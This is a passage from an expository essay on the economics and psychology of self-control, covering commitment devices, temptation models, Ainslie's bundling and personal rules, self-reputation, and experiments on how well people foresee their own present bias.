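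She can commit to a deadline that forces her to do the task on the first day, whatever the effort costs. A contract that excused her on very busy days might be better, but nobody else can check how busy she is. Under the deadline, the effort costs her $20 on average. With these numbers, Laibson's equations imply that without a deadline she will wait for a day when the effort costs less than about $14.70, and that effort and delays together will cost her just under $16 on average. The deadline would therefore leave her about $4 worse off, so she is right to decline it even though she foresees that she will procrastinate. Someone with no present bias would wait for a day when the effort costs less than $20 and would pay $15 in all on average, so her self-control problem costs her only about a dollar.

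She wants even a free deadline only if each day's delay loses her between roughly $11 and $37. She prefers to wait for an easy day if the loss is smaller, and would do the task on the first day without a deadline if it is larger. Naivety narrows this range. If she expects a β of 0.85, she wants a deadline only for losses between about $15 and $27, and if she is fully naive she never wants one.

Charging for the device reduces demand further. Laibson guesses that setting up a contract would cost about $5 in fees and trouble. At that price, the sophisticated person buys one only if the effort cost hardly varies or varies by an absurd $160 or so either side of its $20 average. The partially naive person who expects 0.85 will not pay $5 even when the task costs exactly $20 every day. She expects to get on with the task as soon as $20 is less than 0.85 of what further delay would cost her, so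 she expects to lose at most 20/0.85, or $23.53, in total. She will therefore pay no more than $3.53 for the device.

Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower that survives only under special parameterizations". His calculations concern a single kind of task and a single, very blunt device, and he says that other reasonable numbers produce demand for commitment. He also expects people to use devices that are free or nearly free. His model implies that a lack of locks and contracts doesn't show that people fail to foresee their lapses, since some may foresee them perfectly well and decide that the available devices are not worth using.

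An experiment by the economists Mark Dean and McNeill, described in Dean's lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control* (2022), lends some support to the part about flexibility. Participants did sums for money and chose between payment contracts. One contract paid only those who finished 50 sums, while another also paid a smaller amount for stopping at 20. A person worried about slacking might prefer the contract without the easy target. Of 124 participants, 7 wanted a restriction of this kind and 43 strictly preferred to keep both targets. The task may not have tempted people much to slack, so the experiment is better evidence that people value flexibility than that they rarely value commitment.

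### Binding without foreseeing a lapse

In the temptation models mentioned earlier, a person may pay to be spared the effort of resisting an option that she expects to refuse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, work out such a model for a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses something from it. Each item has a value u, which is how good it is in her considered judgement, and a temptation value v, which is how strongly it pulls at her when it is in front of her. The menu A is worth

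U(A) = max[u + v] − max v,

where each maximum is taken over the items on the menu. She picks the item with the highest u + v. The temptation value of the most tempting item is then subtracted, so she pays for whatever she resists.

Suppose that salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and that cake has u = 6 and v = 3. A menu with only salad is worth 10. With both on the menu she still eats the salad, since 10 + 0 is more than 6 + 3, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7, where the 3 is the cost of self-control. She would give up as much as 3 units to have the cake taken off the menu, although she knows she would not eat it.

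The same formula covers lapses. If the cake's temptation value were 5, then u + v would be 11 for the cake and she would eat it. The full menu would be worth 11 − 5 = 6, the same as a menu with only cake. Removing the cake would then raise the menu's value by 4, the full difference in value between a salad and a cake.

To have a reason to bind, she still has to know that the cake will tempt her and roughly how unpleasant it will be to refuse. She is forecasting a feeling, whereas Strotz's man needs to forecast what he will choose. Her preferences also stay the same between the two stages. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, argue that their approach accounts for the preference reversals behind the theory of inconsistent preferences while keeping the person consistent. Ericson and Laibson sort theories of impatience by whether preferences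 are consistent and whether people want commitment, and they find theories for all four combinations. Inconsistent preferences and a wish to bind therefore need not go together.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, adding an ice-cream sundae to a menu of salad and cake can make it harder for someone to choose the salad, but if she doesn't want the sundae enough to eat it, it cannot make her switch from salad to cake. Noor and Takeoka (2015) object in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control* that temptation weakens self-control itself, so a person who could refuse the cake when it is the only temptation may give in to it when the sundae is there too. Such a person has more reason to shorten the menu, and will find it harder to predict what she will do if she doesn't.

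The economist Séverine Toussaert tested the model in a laboratory experiment that Dean describes. Her 120 participants had to watch a number on a screen for up to an hour and report it at random moments, for $2 each time. As a temptation, they could read another participant's account of an incredible event in their life, but they would then be paid for four reports instead of five. Participants ranked three arrangements: no story, the story, or a free choice later. No story came first, free choice second and the story last for 43 participants, as the model predicts for someone who finds resisting unpleasant. Random ranking would have produced about nine. Only one of the 43 said that a person with the same ranking would read the story if she could.

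This is close to the salad case, with people removing an option they expected to refuse. But participants gave up little by ranking the options. When Toussaert also counted what they would pay to get the arrangement they preferred, the 43 fell to 28, and none of those 28 expected to give in. Curiosity about a stranger's story is also a mild temptation next to alcohol or tobacco, so the experiment shows that this motive exists but not how much of everyday self-binding it explains.

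*Conquering the inner couch potato*, an experiment on rewards that require effort or waiting, found a similar pattern in people's behavior. Participants often committed in advance to the larger reward, though those who chose it hardly ever gave up partway. They also committed more often when the larger reward was worth more relative to the smaller one. The experimenters suggest that participants were making the effort more attractive by removing the alternative, and that they had little need to guard against failures of will.

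O'Donoghue and Rabin list other ways a person can appear to bind herself against a lapse. Someone who buys crisps in small, expensive packets may be rationing herself, or she may believe each time that she won't want many. Locked savings often pay more than accessible ones, which attracts naive people too. Laibson (2018) says in a lecture that naive people bind themselves only in return for some compensating benefit, such as a higher interest rate. In the running example, a naive person would let someone lock away the 6 in return for any payment, however small, because she is sure that she will never want it. The lock would then prevent a lapse that she had not foreseen.

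## How does Ainslie explain willpower without outside constraint?

In the present-bias models of the last section, a person who can still choose either option takes the 6 units, because nothing in those models makes waiting more attractive at that moment. Yet people do refuse cigarettes they have in their pockets. Since the 1970s, George Ainslie has studied how they do it. He calls his theory picoeconomics, an economics one level below microeconomics, in which the bargaining is between motives inside one person.

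### Competing rewards

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, adopts the psychologist William James's standard for willpower, which is that the person resists temptation while holding both options steadily in view. A smoker who throws away the cigarettes, or thinks about something else until the craving passes, doesn't meet this standard. In Ainslie's account, a person always takes the option that promises the greatest reward, after discounting for delay, at the moment of choice. He doesn't assume a faculty of will that adds force to one side.

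Hyperbolic discounting then produces temporary preferences, as when the 6 units become preferred to the 10 in the last half day. Ainslie treats the motives behind each reward as an "interest" that can act against its rival only while it is the stronger of the two. Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* (2001) illustrates this with the journals of the novelist John Cheever, who woke in the small hours disgusted by drink but still reached for the whiskey every noon. Each time, his preference for an evening's work returned too late for him to get the work done.

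The morning interest can use locks and friends, as Schelling's smokers do, and Ainslie had shown in the 1970s that even pigeons will peck a key to prevent a later temptation. But people can evade outside devices. Scott-Kakures mentions a man who tells everyone he has quit smoking, then takes long solitary drives into the country to smoke. A personal rule, such as "no drink before nine in the evening", has no lock or witness to enforce it, so the theory has to explain why anyone would keep one.

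### Adding up a series of choices

Suppose the choice between 6 units now and 10 a day later comes round six times, every third day, and the person decides all six at once. If values simply add up, a series is worth

V = A/(1 + kD₁) + A/(1 + kD₂) + … + A/(1 + kD₆),

where each D is the delay until one of the rewards. The six larger rewards arrive after 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 days. With k = 1 they are worth 5 + 2 + 1.25 + 0.91 + 0.71 + 0.59 = 10.46. The smaller ones arrive after 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 days and are worth 6 + 1.5 + 0.86 + 0.6 + 0.46 + 0.38 = 9.79. She therefore prefers to wait six times, although in a single choice she prefers the 6 to the 10 by 6 to 5. Four choices are already enough to turn the preference round, and three fall just short, at 8.25 against 8.36.

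The smaller reward is valued more than the larger one only when it is immediate, and in a series of choices only the first pair offers an immediate reward. In each later pair, the larger reward is valued more. These differences are small, but a hyperbolic discount curve falls slowly at long delays, so together they outweigh the smaller reward's advantage in the first pair. Ainslie calls combining choices in this way bundling.

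With exponential discounting, bundling doesn't change the choice. The impatient person with a daily factor of 0.5 also values the larger reward at 5 and the smaller one at 6. Each later pair has the same proportions and is an eighth of the size of the pair before it, so the smaller reward is worth more in every pair and in the whole series. With present bias, bundling can reverse the choice. If β = 0.55 and there is no other discounting, waiting six times is worth 6 × 5.5 = 33 and lapsing six times is worth 6 + 5 × 3.3 = 22.5.

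| How she discounts | One choice: waiting against lapsing | Six choices: waiting against lapsing |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 5 against 6 | 10.46 against 9.79 |
| Exponential, factor 0.5 | 5 against 6 | 5.71 against 6.86 |
| Present bias, β = 0.55 | 5.5 against 6 | 33 against 22.5 |
| Present bias, β = 0.55, and a daily factor of 0.7 | 3.85 against 6 | 5.85 against 7.71 |

An experiment in which people become more patient when they choose in bundles counts against purely exponential discounting, but it doesn't distinguish hyperbolic discounting from present bias. Ainslie concedes that the present-bias model can produce the effect, but objects that it does so only for people who already discount the rest of the future very little. The last row of the table supports him. If each day of delay also takes away 30 per cent of a reward's value, the later pairs count for so little that no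 number of them outweighs the first. He argues that such low discounting is itself an achievement that needs explaining, since infants discount steeply, and so do adults when the reward is relief from boredom or an unpleasant noise. Economists who estimate that δ is close to 1 would reply that they found it in the data. The two sides then disagree about whether adults' mild discounting of the distant future comes before self-control or results from it, and bundling experiments on adults can't settle that.

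### Today's choice as a test case

Bundling explains why a person would want to be patient over the whole series, but not how she stays patient when she faces the six choices one at a time. Taking the 6 today and waiting on the other five occasions is worth 6 + 5.46 = 11.46 to her, more than the 10.46 for waiting every time. The same plan will attract her again the next day, and at every choice after that.

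According to Ainslie, she holds back because she doesn't fully know what she will do on those later occasions, and her choice today is her best evidence. If she takes the 6 now, she has to expect to keep taking it. The five later choices are worth 5.46 to her if she waits each time and 3.79 if she lapses each time, a difference of 1.67. A lapse today gains her 1 unit, so she waits if it would lower her estimate of her chance of waiting later by more than 1/1.67, or 60 percentage points. With twelve choices in the series, a drop of 40 points would be enough. Ainslie calls this process recursive self-prediction because her prediction affects her choice, which then changes her prediction.

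Ainslie compares a person's successive selves to the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by cheating today but all do better if everyone cooperates. Two trading partners stay honest because each could retaliate. As Schelling saw, a person can't retaliate against her own past, but her later self can lose confidence. A recovering alcoholic fears that if she takes one drink, tomorrow's self will see no point in staying sober, since her sobriety will look unlikely to last. Ainslie calls this intertemporal bargaining. Shefrin and Thaler's model treats the planner and the doers as separate agents, while in Ainslie's the same person can be either, depending on whether she is looking at one choice or at the series it seems to represent.

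His main argument for this is a thought experiment devised by his collaborator John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today whatever she does now, refusing seems unnecessary, so in either case she may as well smoke. In the arithmetic above, today's choice no longer affects her estimate, so the drop is zero. Her restraint was worth the trouble only while her future smoking was undecided and seemed to depend on today's choice.

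The example is persuasive up to a point, but it relies on the reader's sense of what the smoker would do. Ainslie admits that people hardly ever describe their willpower this way when asked, and that they recognise the role of precedent mainly through such puzzles. He also has to allow that people can predict themselves without words, through a vague sense that they will probably keep doing what they have just done.

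### Rules, excuses and collapse

In this theory, a personal rule defines which choices count as test cases. People usually cheat on a rule by arguing that the present case doesn't count. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve isn't evidence of how she will act the rest of the year. If she is right, she gets the equivalent of the 11.46. But she can make the same argument about her birthday, then a friend's birthday, then Saturdays. An exception is safe only if she will rarely find another like it, and she is judging that while she wants the drink.

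This gives bright lines a purpose missing from Schelling's account. His rule allowing tobacco only after the evening meal invited disputes about what counted as a meal, and every successful dispute made the rule worth less. There is no such room for dispute between some drinking and none. Ainslie thinks this is why most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only about 5 per cent of dieters keep their weight off. Everyone has to eat something, and one diet is as good as another, so a dieter can always replace the rule she has just broken. He uses the same contrast against the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that willpower works like a muscle, since a muscle should be no weaker against cake than against cigarettes. The comparison is loose, because dieters also differ from smokers in their hunger and in how their bodies respond to weight loss.

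A rule without exceptions may also be easy to keep. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the effort of refusing the cake always equals its temptation value. Ainslie objects that self-control takes less effort the surer people are that they will succeed. Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining then takes little effort.

The rule is strong because each choice affects a person's confidence that she will keep it, which is also why a lapse does so much damage. Suppose the person in the running example has just broken her rule and now thinks that, even if she waits today, she has only an even chance of keeping it later. Another lapse can lower that estimate by at most 50 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile only if a lapse would lower it by at least 60, so she takes the 6, and her estimate falls further. Clinicians call the sudden loss of confidence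 after a first lapse the abstinence violation effect. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) cites Baumeister and his colleagues as observing that zero-tolerance campaigns such as "Just Say No" can backfire in this way, because a minor transgression leads people to abandon the whole resolution.

Rules can also make people too strict with themselves. If every choice is a test, a person may refuse a pleasure that she would endorse on reflection, because giving in would look like weakness. Scott-Kakures reports that Ainslie regards this as an inherent drawback of willpower. He thinks choosing by rule encourages compulsion and self-deception, and dulls the appetite on which the rewards depend. Some evidence suggests that people notice this problem in themselves. In a study by Kivetz and Simonson that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people who might win a prize chose in advance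 between a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, and cash of equal or greater value. About a quarter took the luxury, compared with 8 per cent who preferred a practical prize to cash. Those who took the luxury explained that they would have spent the cash on something like the rent, so their choice bound them against their own thrift.

### Experiments on bundling

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello ran the best-known test in 2001, with undergraduates and real money. They first used auctions to find two sums for each student that produced a preference reversal. The student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. Then they offered the immediate choice again and told the student that it would recur after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days.

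The students fell into three groups. Those in the free condition could choose differently on each occasion, and 33 per cent switched to the larger sum. Those in the suggested condition were equally free, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, and 46 per cent switched. Those in the forced condition made one choice for all five occasions, and 84 per cent switched. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

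The forced condition supports the idea that people see a series of choices differently from a single choice, but it is weak evidence about willpower because the students had no later chance to lapse. The suggested condition is the one relevant to test cases, but its 13-point gain over the free condition was not statistically significant in a sample of that size. Bénabou and Tirole put more weight on the free condition. A third of the students in it switched after learning only that the choice would recur, which suggests that some people treat a choice as a precedent without prompting. But some of them might have switched anyway if asked a second time, because Kirby and Guastello had picked each pair of sums close to the point where the student's preference changed.

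In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) tested bundling on rats. One lever delivered sugar water at once and the other after three seconds. They adjusted the immediate amount until the rats liked both levers equally. When a single press delivered the chosen reward three times in a row, the rats chose the delayed reward more often. Rats have no cultural ideal of patience and no wish to please an experimenter, so the result suggests that adding up a series is a basic feature of how animals value rewards. However, the experiment corresponds to the forced condition, because one press settled all three deliveries and left the rats nothing to resist on the second and third.

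Hofmeyr and colleagues, including Ainslie and Don Ross, repeated the money experiment with students, half of whom smoked. The students chose between a smaller sum in one day and a larger one in ten days, and expected to face the same choice every two weeks, four to six times. The smokers became more patient when they had to choose for the whole series, and also when the experimenters only suggested that the first choice would predict the rest. A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, found four experiments on bundling, three of them with positive results. In 2021, Stein and Madden's *Choice bundling, unpacked* described bundling as a method known to increase preference for larger-later rewards, and compared bundles of three and nine payments in 252 people to see whether longer series work better. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed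 Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers, found a stronger effect for losses than for rewards, which matters because the future consequences of smoking are mostly harmful.

Khan and Dhar found the opposite effect. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?* (2007), they offered 80 students a free rental of a highbrow or lowbrow film for the coming weekend. Half of the students knew that they would choose another film the following week. Of these, 80 per cent took a lowbrow film for the first weekend, against 57.5 per cent of those who expected only one choice. Khan and Dhar explain that people expect to choose better next time and so feel less guilty about indulging now. In a further experiment, participants' current choices changed when their beliefs about their next choice were altered.

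The two sets of results are more compatible than they first appear. "Indulge now and be good from next week" is the plan worth 11.46 in the running example, and Khan and Dhar's students seem to have chosen it. In Ainslie's theory, people will do so unless they take the present choice as a sign of the later ones. Khan and Dhar similarly point out that the argument from adding up depends on people thinking their present choice predicts their future ones, which is more natural for a smoker than for someone picking a film. Drawing attention to the future therefore doesn't by itself strengthen anyone's will, because a person who sees a series of choices and is optimistic about herself has a better excuse to indulge now than one who sees a single choice.

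### Self-reputation

Bénabou and Tirole found Ainslie "elusive" on why a lapse today should make a lapse tomorrow more likely, and they supplied their own answer. In their model, a person doesn't know how strong her will is. She learns about it from her own behaviour, much as other people learn about it from watching her.

The model covers two days, say Saturday and Sunday. Each morning a drinker can start drinking at once or try to abstain. If she tries, she faces a craving in the afternoon and either holds out or gives up. The following numbers are an illustration that satisfies the model's conditions:

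- Drinking from the morning is worth 4 units, but at that moment it pulls as hard as 6 units later would.
- Holding out costs 3 units of craving in the afternoon and brings 10 units later.
- Trying and then giving up brings 5 units later.
- In the afternoon, a weak-willed person multiplies later units by β = 0.55 and a strong-willed one by two thirds.

Left to herself in the afternoon, the weak-willed drinker compares 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 for holding out with 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 for giving up, and gives up. The strong-willed one compares 3.67 with 3.33 and holds out. The drinker doesn't know beforehand which type she is. She finds out when she feels the craving, but Bénabou and Tirole assume that by the next day she can recall only what she did, not how strong the craving was. They cite experiments in which people remember pain and craving poorly.

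On Sunday morning, trying is worth 7 units if she is strong and 5 if she is weak. The competing pull is 6, so she tries only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that she is strong. That gives her a reason to hold out on Saturday even if she is weak. If she gives up and remembers it, she will conclude on Sunday that she is weak, start drinking in the morning, and get 4 units instead of 5. On Saturday afternoon that lost unit counts as 0.55, more than the 0.25 she would gain by giving up. So she holds out, provided that she began the weekend with enough confidence and would have more than about a 45 per cent chance of remembering a lapse.

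In this example, accurate self-knowledge would hurt her. If she had known from the start that her β was 0.55, she would have started drinking on both mornings and got 8 units in all. Not knowing, she gets 7 on Saturday and 5 on Sunday. In the model, expecting to fail can produce the failure, as Schelling worried. Her self-prediction controls her behaviour because it is uncertain.

Keeping a record makes a person more likely to remember a lapse, which fits the experience of therapists whose patients indulge less when they write down each indulgence. The same effect may explain why families put money for rent and food in separate envelopes, although nothing stops them from moving it. Outside constraint, which the earlier theories treat as a remedy for weak will, can prevent a strong will from developing. If strict parents force a child to behave on Saturday, she learns nothing about her own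 will and may be less ready to test it on Sunday, when nobody is watching.

Bénabou and Tirole also let the craving vary in strength, so that giving up is sometimes reasonable. A person who starts out confident enough and can later check whether her excuse was genuine can keep a rule that makes exceptions for real hardship. If she can always invent an excuse afterwards, that rule breaks down, and she either loses some of her self-control on ordinary days or holds out on days when she should not. Even a strong-willed person may hold out when it does her more harm than good, for fear that one sensible exception would make her see herself as weak. In Bénabou and Tirole's view, misers, workaholics and anorexics seem to care too much about the future because they are afraid of caring too little about it.

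Ainslie welcomes most of these conclusions but thinks that Bénabou and Tirole reach them indirectly. Because they start from present bias, they have to assume that people forget how strong their temptations were. Ainslie needs only a hyperbolic curve and some doubt about one's later choices. Bénabou and Tirole's version has the advantage of specifying exactly what a lapse reveals, a low β, and therefore when a lapse should do no harm. Neither version has been tested directly. Bénabou and Tirole say that no study had examined whether reputation with oneself gives rules their force, and they cite Kirby and Guastello's results as support for a closely related idea.

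### Is a precedent a reason?

The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a difficulty in 1999 that Scott-Kakures thinks remains pressing. Scott-Kakures describes a drinker who abstained yesterday and faces the same choice today. The drinker may conclude from yesterday's choice that she will abstain again, but this is a prediction an observer could make, and it doesn't give her a reason to abstain. Yesterday's choice may be good evidence of what she will do today without helping to cause it.

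The same doubt applies to future choices. If abstaining today is only a sign that she is the sort of person who will abstain later, abstaining to get that sign seems confused. But people do behave this way. Bénabou and Tirole mention an experiment in which the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky asked participants to keep a hand in very cold water. Those who believed that tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart kept their hand in longer, and those who believed it was a sign of a bad heart took it out sooner, though doing so could not change the condition of their heart.

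Ainslie answers that today's choice affects later ones by changing what the person expects of herself. After a lapse, the alcoholic has less reason to refuse the next drink, because the long sobriety that refusing was meant to protect has become less likely. Her reason to abstain today is the sobriety still ahead of her, and her record matters only because it affects how much of that she can hope to get. This differs from the cold water case because her expectations affect her future drinking, whereas a person's beliefs don't change the state of their heart. If someone's later choices would be the same whether or not she was confident, today's choice would only be a sign of them, and Bratman's objection would stand.

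### Does the bargain hold together?

The economist Andrew Musau tested the comparison with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2009. He calculated how each kind of discounting affects the incentive to cooperate and concluded that none supports cooperation, so successive selves would not bargain. Ainslie replied that Musau had wrongly assumed that the hyperbolic curve gets steeper relative to an exponential one as delays grow. Musau responded in *Hyperbolic discount curves* (2014). The running example supports Ainslie on the shape of the curve, since the hyperbolic discount rate falls as delays grow and the later pairs are valuable enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

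A different problem arises if the person knows which choice is the last. On the sixth occasion her choice can't affect any later ones, so she will take the 6. She can foresee this on the fifth, so she has no reason to wait then either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. A fully sophisticated person, who reasons backwards as O'Donoghue and Rabin's cinema-goer does, would lapse all six times. Kirby and Guastello's students knew that there would be five choices, yet a third of those in the free condition became patient, so people may not reason like this. Even so, the theory requires either a series with no clear end or a person who is unsure of herself. Ainslie assumes the second when he speaks of imperfect self-prediction, and the same uncertainty allows Bénabou and Tirole's model to work over only two days.

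An open-ended series of choices supports too many outcomes. With the same tastes and opportunities, a person has reason to keep her rule if she expects to keep it, and to break it if she expects to break it. Bénabou and Tirole avoid the infinitely repeated version of the game partly for this reason. Ainslie accepts that, under his theory, nobody can predict a person's choice from her incentives alone. That may be true to life, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since either outcome can be made to fit it after the fact.

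### Is discounting the problem?

Ross, who had worked with Ainslie on the smokers, agrees that resolve at its best takes little effort. He used to struggle every night over a third glass of wine, and now stops at two without thinking about it. In *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021), he doubts that the shape of the discount curve is what people have to overcome. He argues that animals in the wild rarely choose between options that differ only in timing. A bee that fills up at a poor patch of flowers may look impatient, but she can see that this patch has no wasp, while the richer one over the hill might. Delay brings uncertainty, so what experimenters record as a discount curve may be a response to risk. In his view, people are unusual because their cultures have given them rules and calculations that turn vague uncertainty into measurable risks, and they can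 apply the same rules to themselves.

In his *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie acknowledged that some of the 26 commentators thought other models could predict the same results, including one that treats delay as risk. He saw no apparent disagreement that people discount hyperbolically, which gives Ross's point too little attention. For personal rules, the source of the curve matters less than it seems, because the arithmetic of the bundle is the same whatever makes distant rewards worth less. The source matters more for whether taking the 6 units is a lapse, since someone who rightly doubts that the 10 units will arrive doesn't need a rule.

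Other evidence casts doubt on whether most people have such a curve. When Ross and other economists fit a separate curve to each adult's choices about money, they find that an exponential curve describes about half of the people better than a hyperbolic one. *Four days later in Cincinnati* tested preference reversal directly by asking people to choose between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later sum several weeks ahead, and again just before the smaller one was due. Those who changed their minds were as likely to become more patient as less, whereas hyperbolic discounting implies that most changes should be towards impatience.

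Ainslie argues that exponential discounting of money is itself a personal rule. People who compete with others over money have good reason to learn to discount it at a steady rate, and with practice the rule comes to feel like a plain perception of what money is worth. Adults who discount money exponentially would then be hyperbolic discounters who have bargained with themselves successfully, and his evidence is that their impatience returns when the reward is immediate comfort. But someone who had never discounted hyperbolically would make the same choices about money, so we can't tell from those choices which account is right. The weeks-ahead test is also of limited use against him, because it used sums of money, and Ramsey's point about borrowing and lending applies to those. A better test would follow the same people through repeated choices about something they crave, and record at each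 choice what they expected to do at the next.

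## How well do people foresee their own lapses?

In most of the theories described so far, how a person deals with temptation depends on what she expects to choose later. Economists often inferred this expectation from whether she accepted a commitment device, but people also accept and decline devices for other reasons. Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, used a working memory test as a substitute measure of foresight. Among their 87 participants, the scores did not help explain which time-inconsistent people accepted commitment offers in the laboratory. A more direct method is to ask people what they will do, offer them a small payment for being right, and then see what they do.

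### How a prediction reveals a belief

The experiments use dull work, such as copying strings of characters, because researchers can set its date and wage. Participants say in advance how many tasks they want to do on a certain day and predict how many they will choose when the day comes. On that day, they choose again.

Suppose each task pays 40 units some weeks later, and doing e tasks takes e²/2 units of effort. When a person plans in advance, the work and the pay are both in the future, so β discounts them equally and doesn't affect her choice. She maximizes 40e − e²/2 and plans 40 tasks. On the day, the effort is immediate but the pay is still to come, so she maximizes β × 40e − e²/2 and does 40β tasks, or 22 if β = 0.55. Dividing the number of tasks she predicts she will do by 40 gives β̂, the β she believes she has. A naive person predicts 40, a sophisticated one predicts 22, and someone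 who predicts 32 believes her β is 0.8.

The payment for accuracy has to be small, or the prediction can become a commitment device. If the sophisticated person earned a bonus for doing exactly the number of tasks she predicted, she could predict 40, the number she wants to do, instead of 22, the number she would otherwise do. On the day, doing 40 tasks instead of 22 would leave her 162 units worse off before the bonus. If the bonus arrives with her wages, she discounts it by β as well, so it must exceed 162/0.55, or about 295 units, to get her to do 40. That is less than a fifth of the 1,600 units she would earn from the tasks. With such a bonus, she would look to the researcher like someone who has no present bias and forecasts perfectly. The same bonus would also get a naive person who predicted 40 to do 40.

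But if the payment is too small, people may answer carelessly. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) drew one of each participant's 15 predictions at random and paid 20 pence if it came close enough to her actual choice. Each accurate prediction was therefore worth about 1.3 pence on average.

### Actual and believed present bias

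Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was due on any later date, which gives an estimated present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. Their predictions of their own choices hardly reflected this difference. The individual estimates imply that participants understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias.

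The participants also seem to have misjudged how they would feel later. Those who chose future work just after finishing a batch of tasks volunteered for less than those who chose just before starting one. Augenblick and Rabin attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present feelings will last.

Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, used a similar design but also asked participants to predict other people's choices. The estimated β was 0.82, but participants behaved as if they believed it was 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves, so they foresaw most of the bias in others and none in themselves. A 2016 draft of the paper also describes a classroom survey in which students were too confident about how early they would hand in an assignment but considerably more accurate about their classmates. The difference was larger among participants who were more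 optimistic about their own free time and enjoyment of the tasks than about other people's.

This result suggests that Odysseus was wise to rely on Circe's general warning. A person may predict her own lapses better by asking how others usually behave than by consulting her own intentions. However, Fedyk's participants were predicting strangers, so the experiment does not show that a friend would predict a particular person well.

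Cerrone and colleagues found more self-knowledge. Of the 138 people they recruited online, 115 completed all three days. Their main analysis covers 80, excluding those with missing answers, those who never varied their choices, and those whose choices most often broke basic patterns such as doing more work for higher pay. On average, these 80 participants assigned 4.17 more tasks to a future day than to the present one, a difference of 14 per cent. They had predicted a difference of 3.09 tasks. Depending on the assumptions, the estimates of β for effort range from 0.70 to 0.79, and those of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88.

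This is some evidence of partial foresight, but the sample is too small to say how much. A fully naive group would predict no difference, and the predicted difference was reliably above zero. It was not reliably smaller than the actual difference, so full foresight is also possible. Under most of their assumptions, Cerrone and colleagues could not statistically rule out a β̂ of 1.

The table applies the studies' main estimates to the running example, with 6 units now and a later reward of varying size. None of these people would lapse if the later reward were 10, since even 0.70 × 10 is 7, but they would if it were only a little larger than 6. The estimates come from studies of unpleasant work, so the table only illustrates how large the errors are.

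| Study | β | β̂ | Later rewards for which she lapses | Later rewards for which she expects to lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | about 1 | 6 to 7.2 | none |
| Fedyk, beliefs about oneself | 0.82 | 1.03 | 6 to 7.3 | none |
| Fedyk, beliefs about others | 0.82 | 0.87 | 6 to 7.3 | 6 to 6.9 |
| Cerrone and colleagues, effort | 0.70 | 0.80 | 6 to 8.6 | 6 to 7.5 |

Zhang and Greiner summarise the earlier studies as finding that people predict a third or less of their present bias. The estimates for the gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?* are close to that. Cerrone and colleagues' participants foresaw about three quarters of theirs, if one compares the 3.09 tasks with the 4.17. One likely reason is that they predicted a day or two ahead, whereas Augenblick and Rabin's participants predicted a week or more ahead. The Cerrone participants also did their tasks between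 choosing and predicting, so they had less reason to repeat the number they had chosen.

All of these estimates may understate present bias. Such experiments usually pick at random which of a participant's choices will count, so even "immediate" work is uncertain when she chooses. Reddinger (2025) had people divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found a stronger present bias when their choices were certain to count.

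### What people get right

Participants in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment chose how many jobs to do, from 3 to 13, with each job made up of several copying tasks. They could earn a payment for predicting their choice to within two jobs, and about 87 per cent of predictions were that close. The present bias amounted to about half a job, so a participant could miss it altogether and still predict accurately enough to earn the payment.

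Most participants foresaw the direction of their bias. When Cerrone and colleagues estimated β and β̂ separately for 77 people, both numbers fell on the same side of 1 for 59 of them. Of these, 39 had a present bias and expected one. The other 20 had and expected the opposite bias, in which people take on more work now than they would assign to a later day. Guessing would have produced a match for about half of the group.

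Participants showed little bias about money on average, with β between 0.93 and 1.09 and β̂ between 0.95 and 1.04. Individuals varied widely, however, and roughly equal numbers were biased towards and against the present. People with a strong bias about effort tended to have one about money too (a correlation of 0.77), but their beliefs about the two biases were only loosely related (0.30). This suggests that people who can predict their own bias about effort cannot necessarily predict their bias about money.

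### Why experience does not correct the forecast

*Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control* (Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, 2024) offers an explanation, based on memory, for why people can repeatedly go to the gym less than they expected without learning from it. In data from a field experiment, gym members overestimated both their past and their future attendance, and they did not remember visits and missed days equally well.

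People who remember their successes better than their lapses can stay wrong indefinitely about how often they lapse. Suppose a woman goes to the gym on 4 days out of 10, remembers every visit, and forgets half of the days she missed. After 10 days she remembers 4 visits and 3 missed days, so she thinks she goes 57 per cent of the time. After 100 days she remembers 40 visits and 30 missed days, so her estimate is still 57 per cent, but she is more certain of it.

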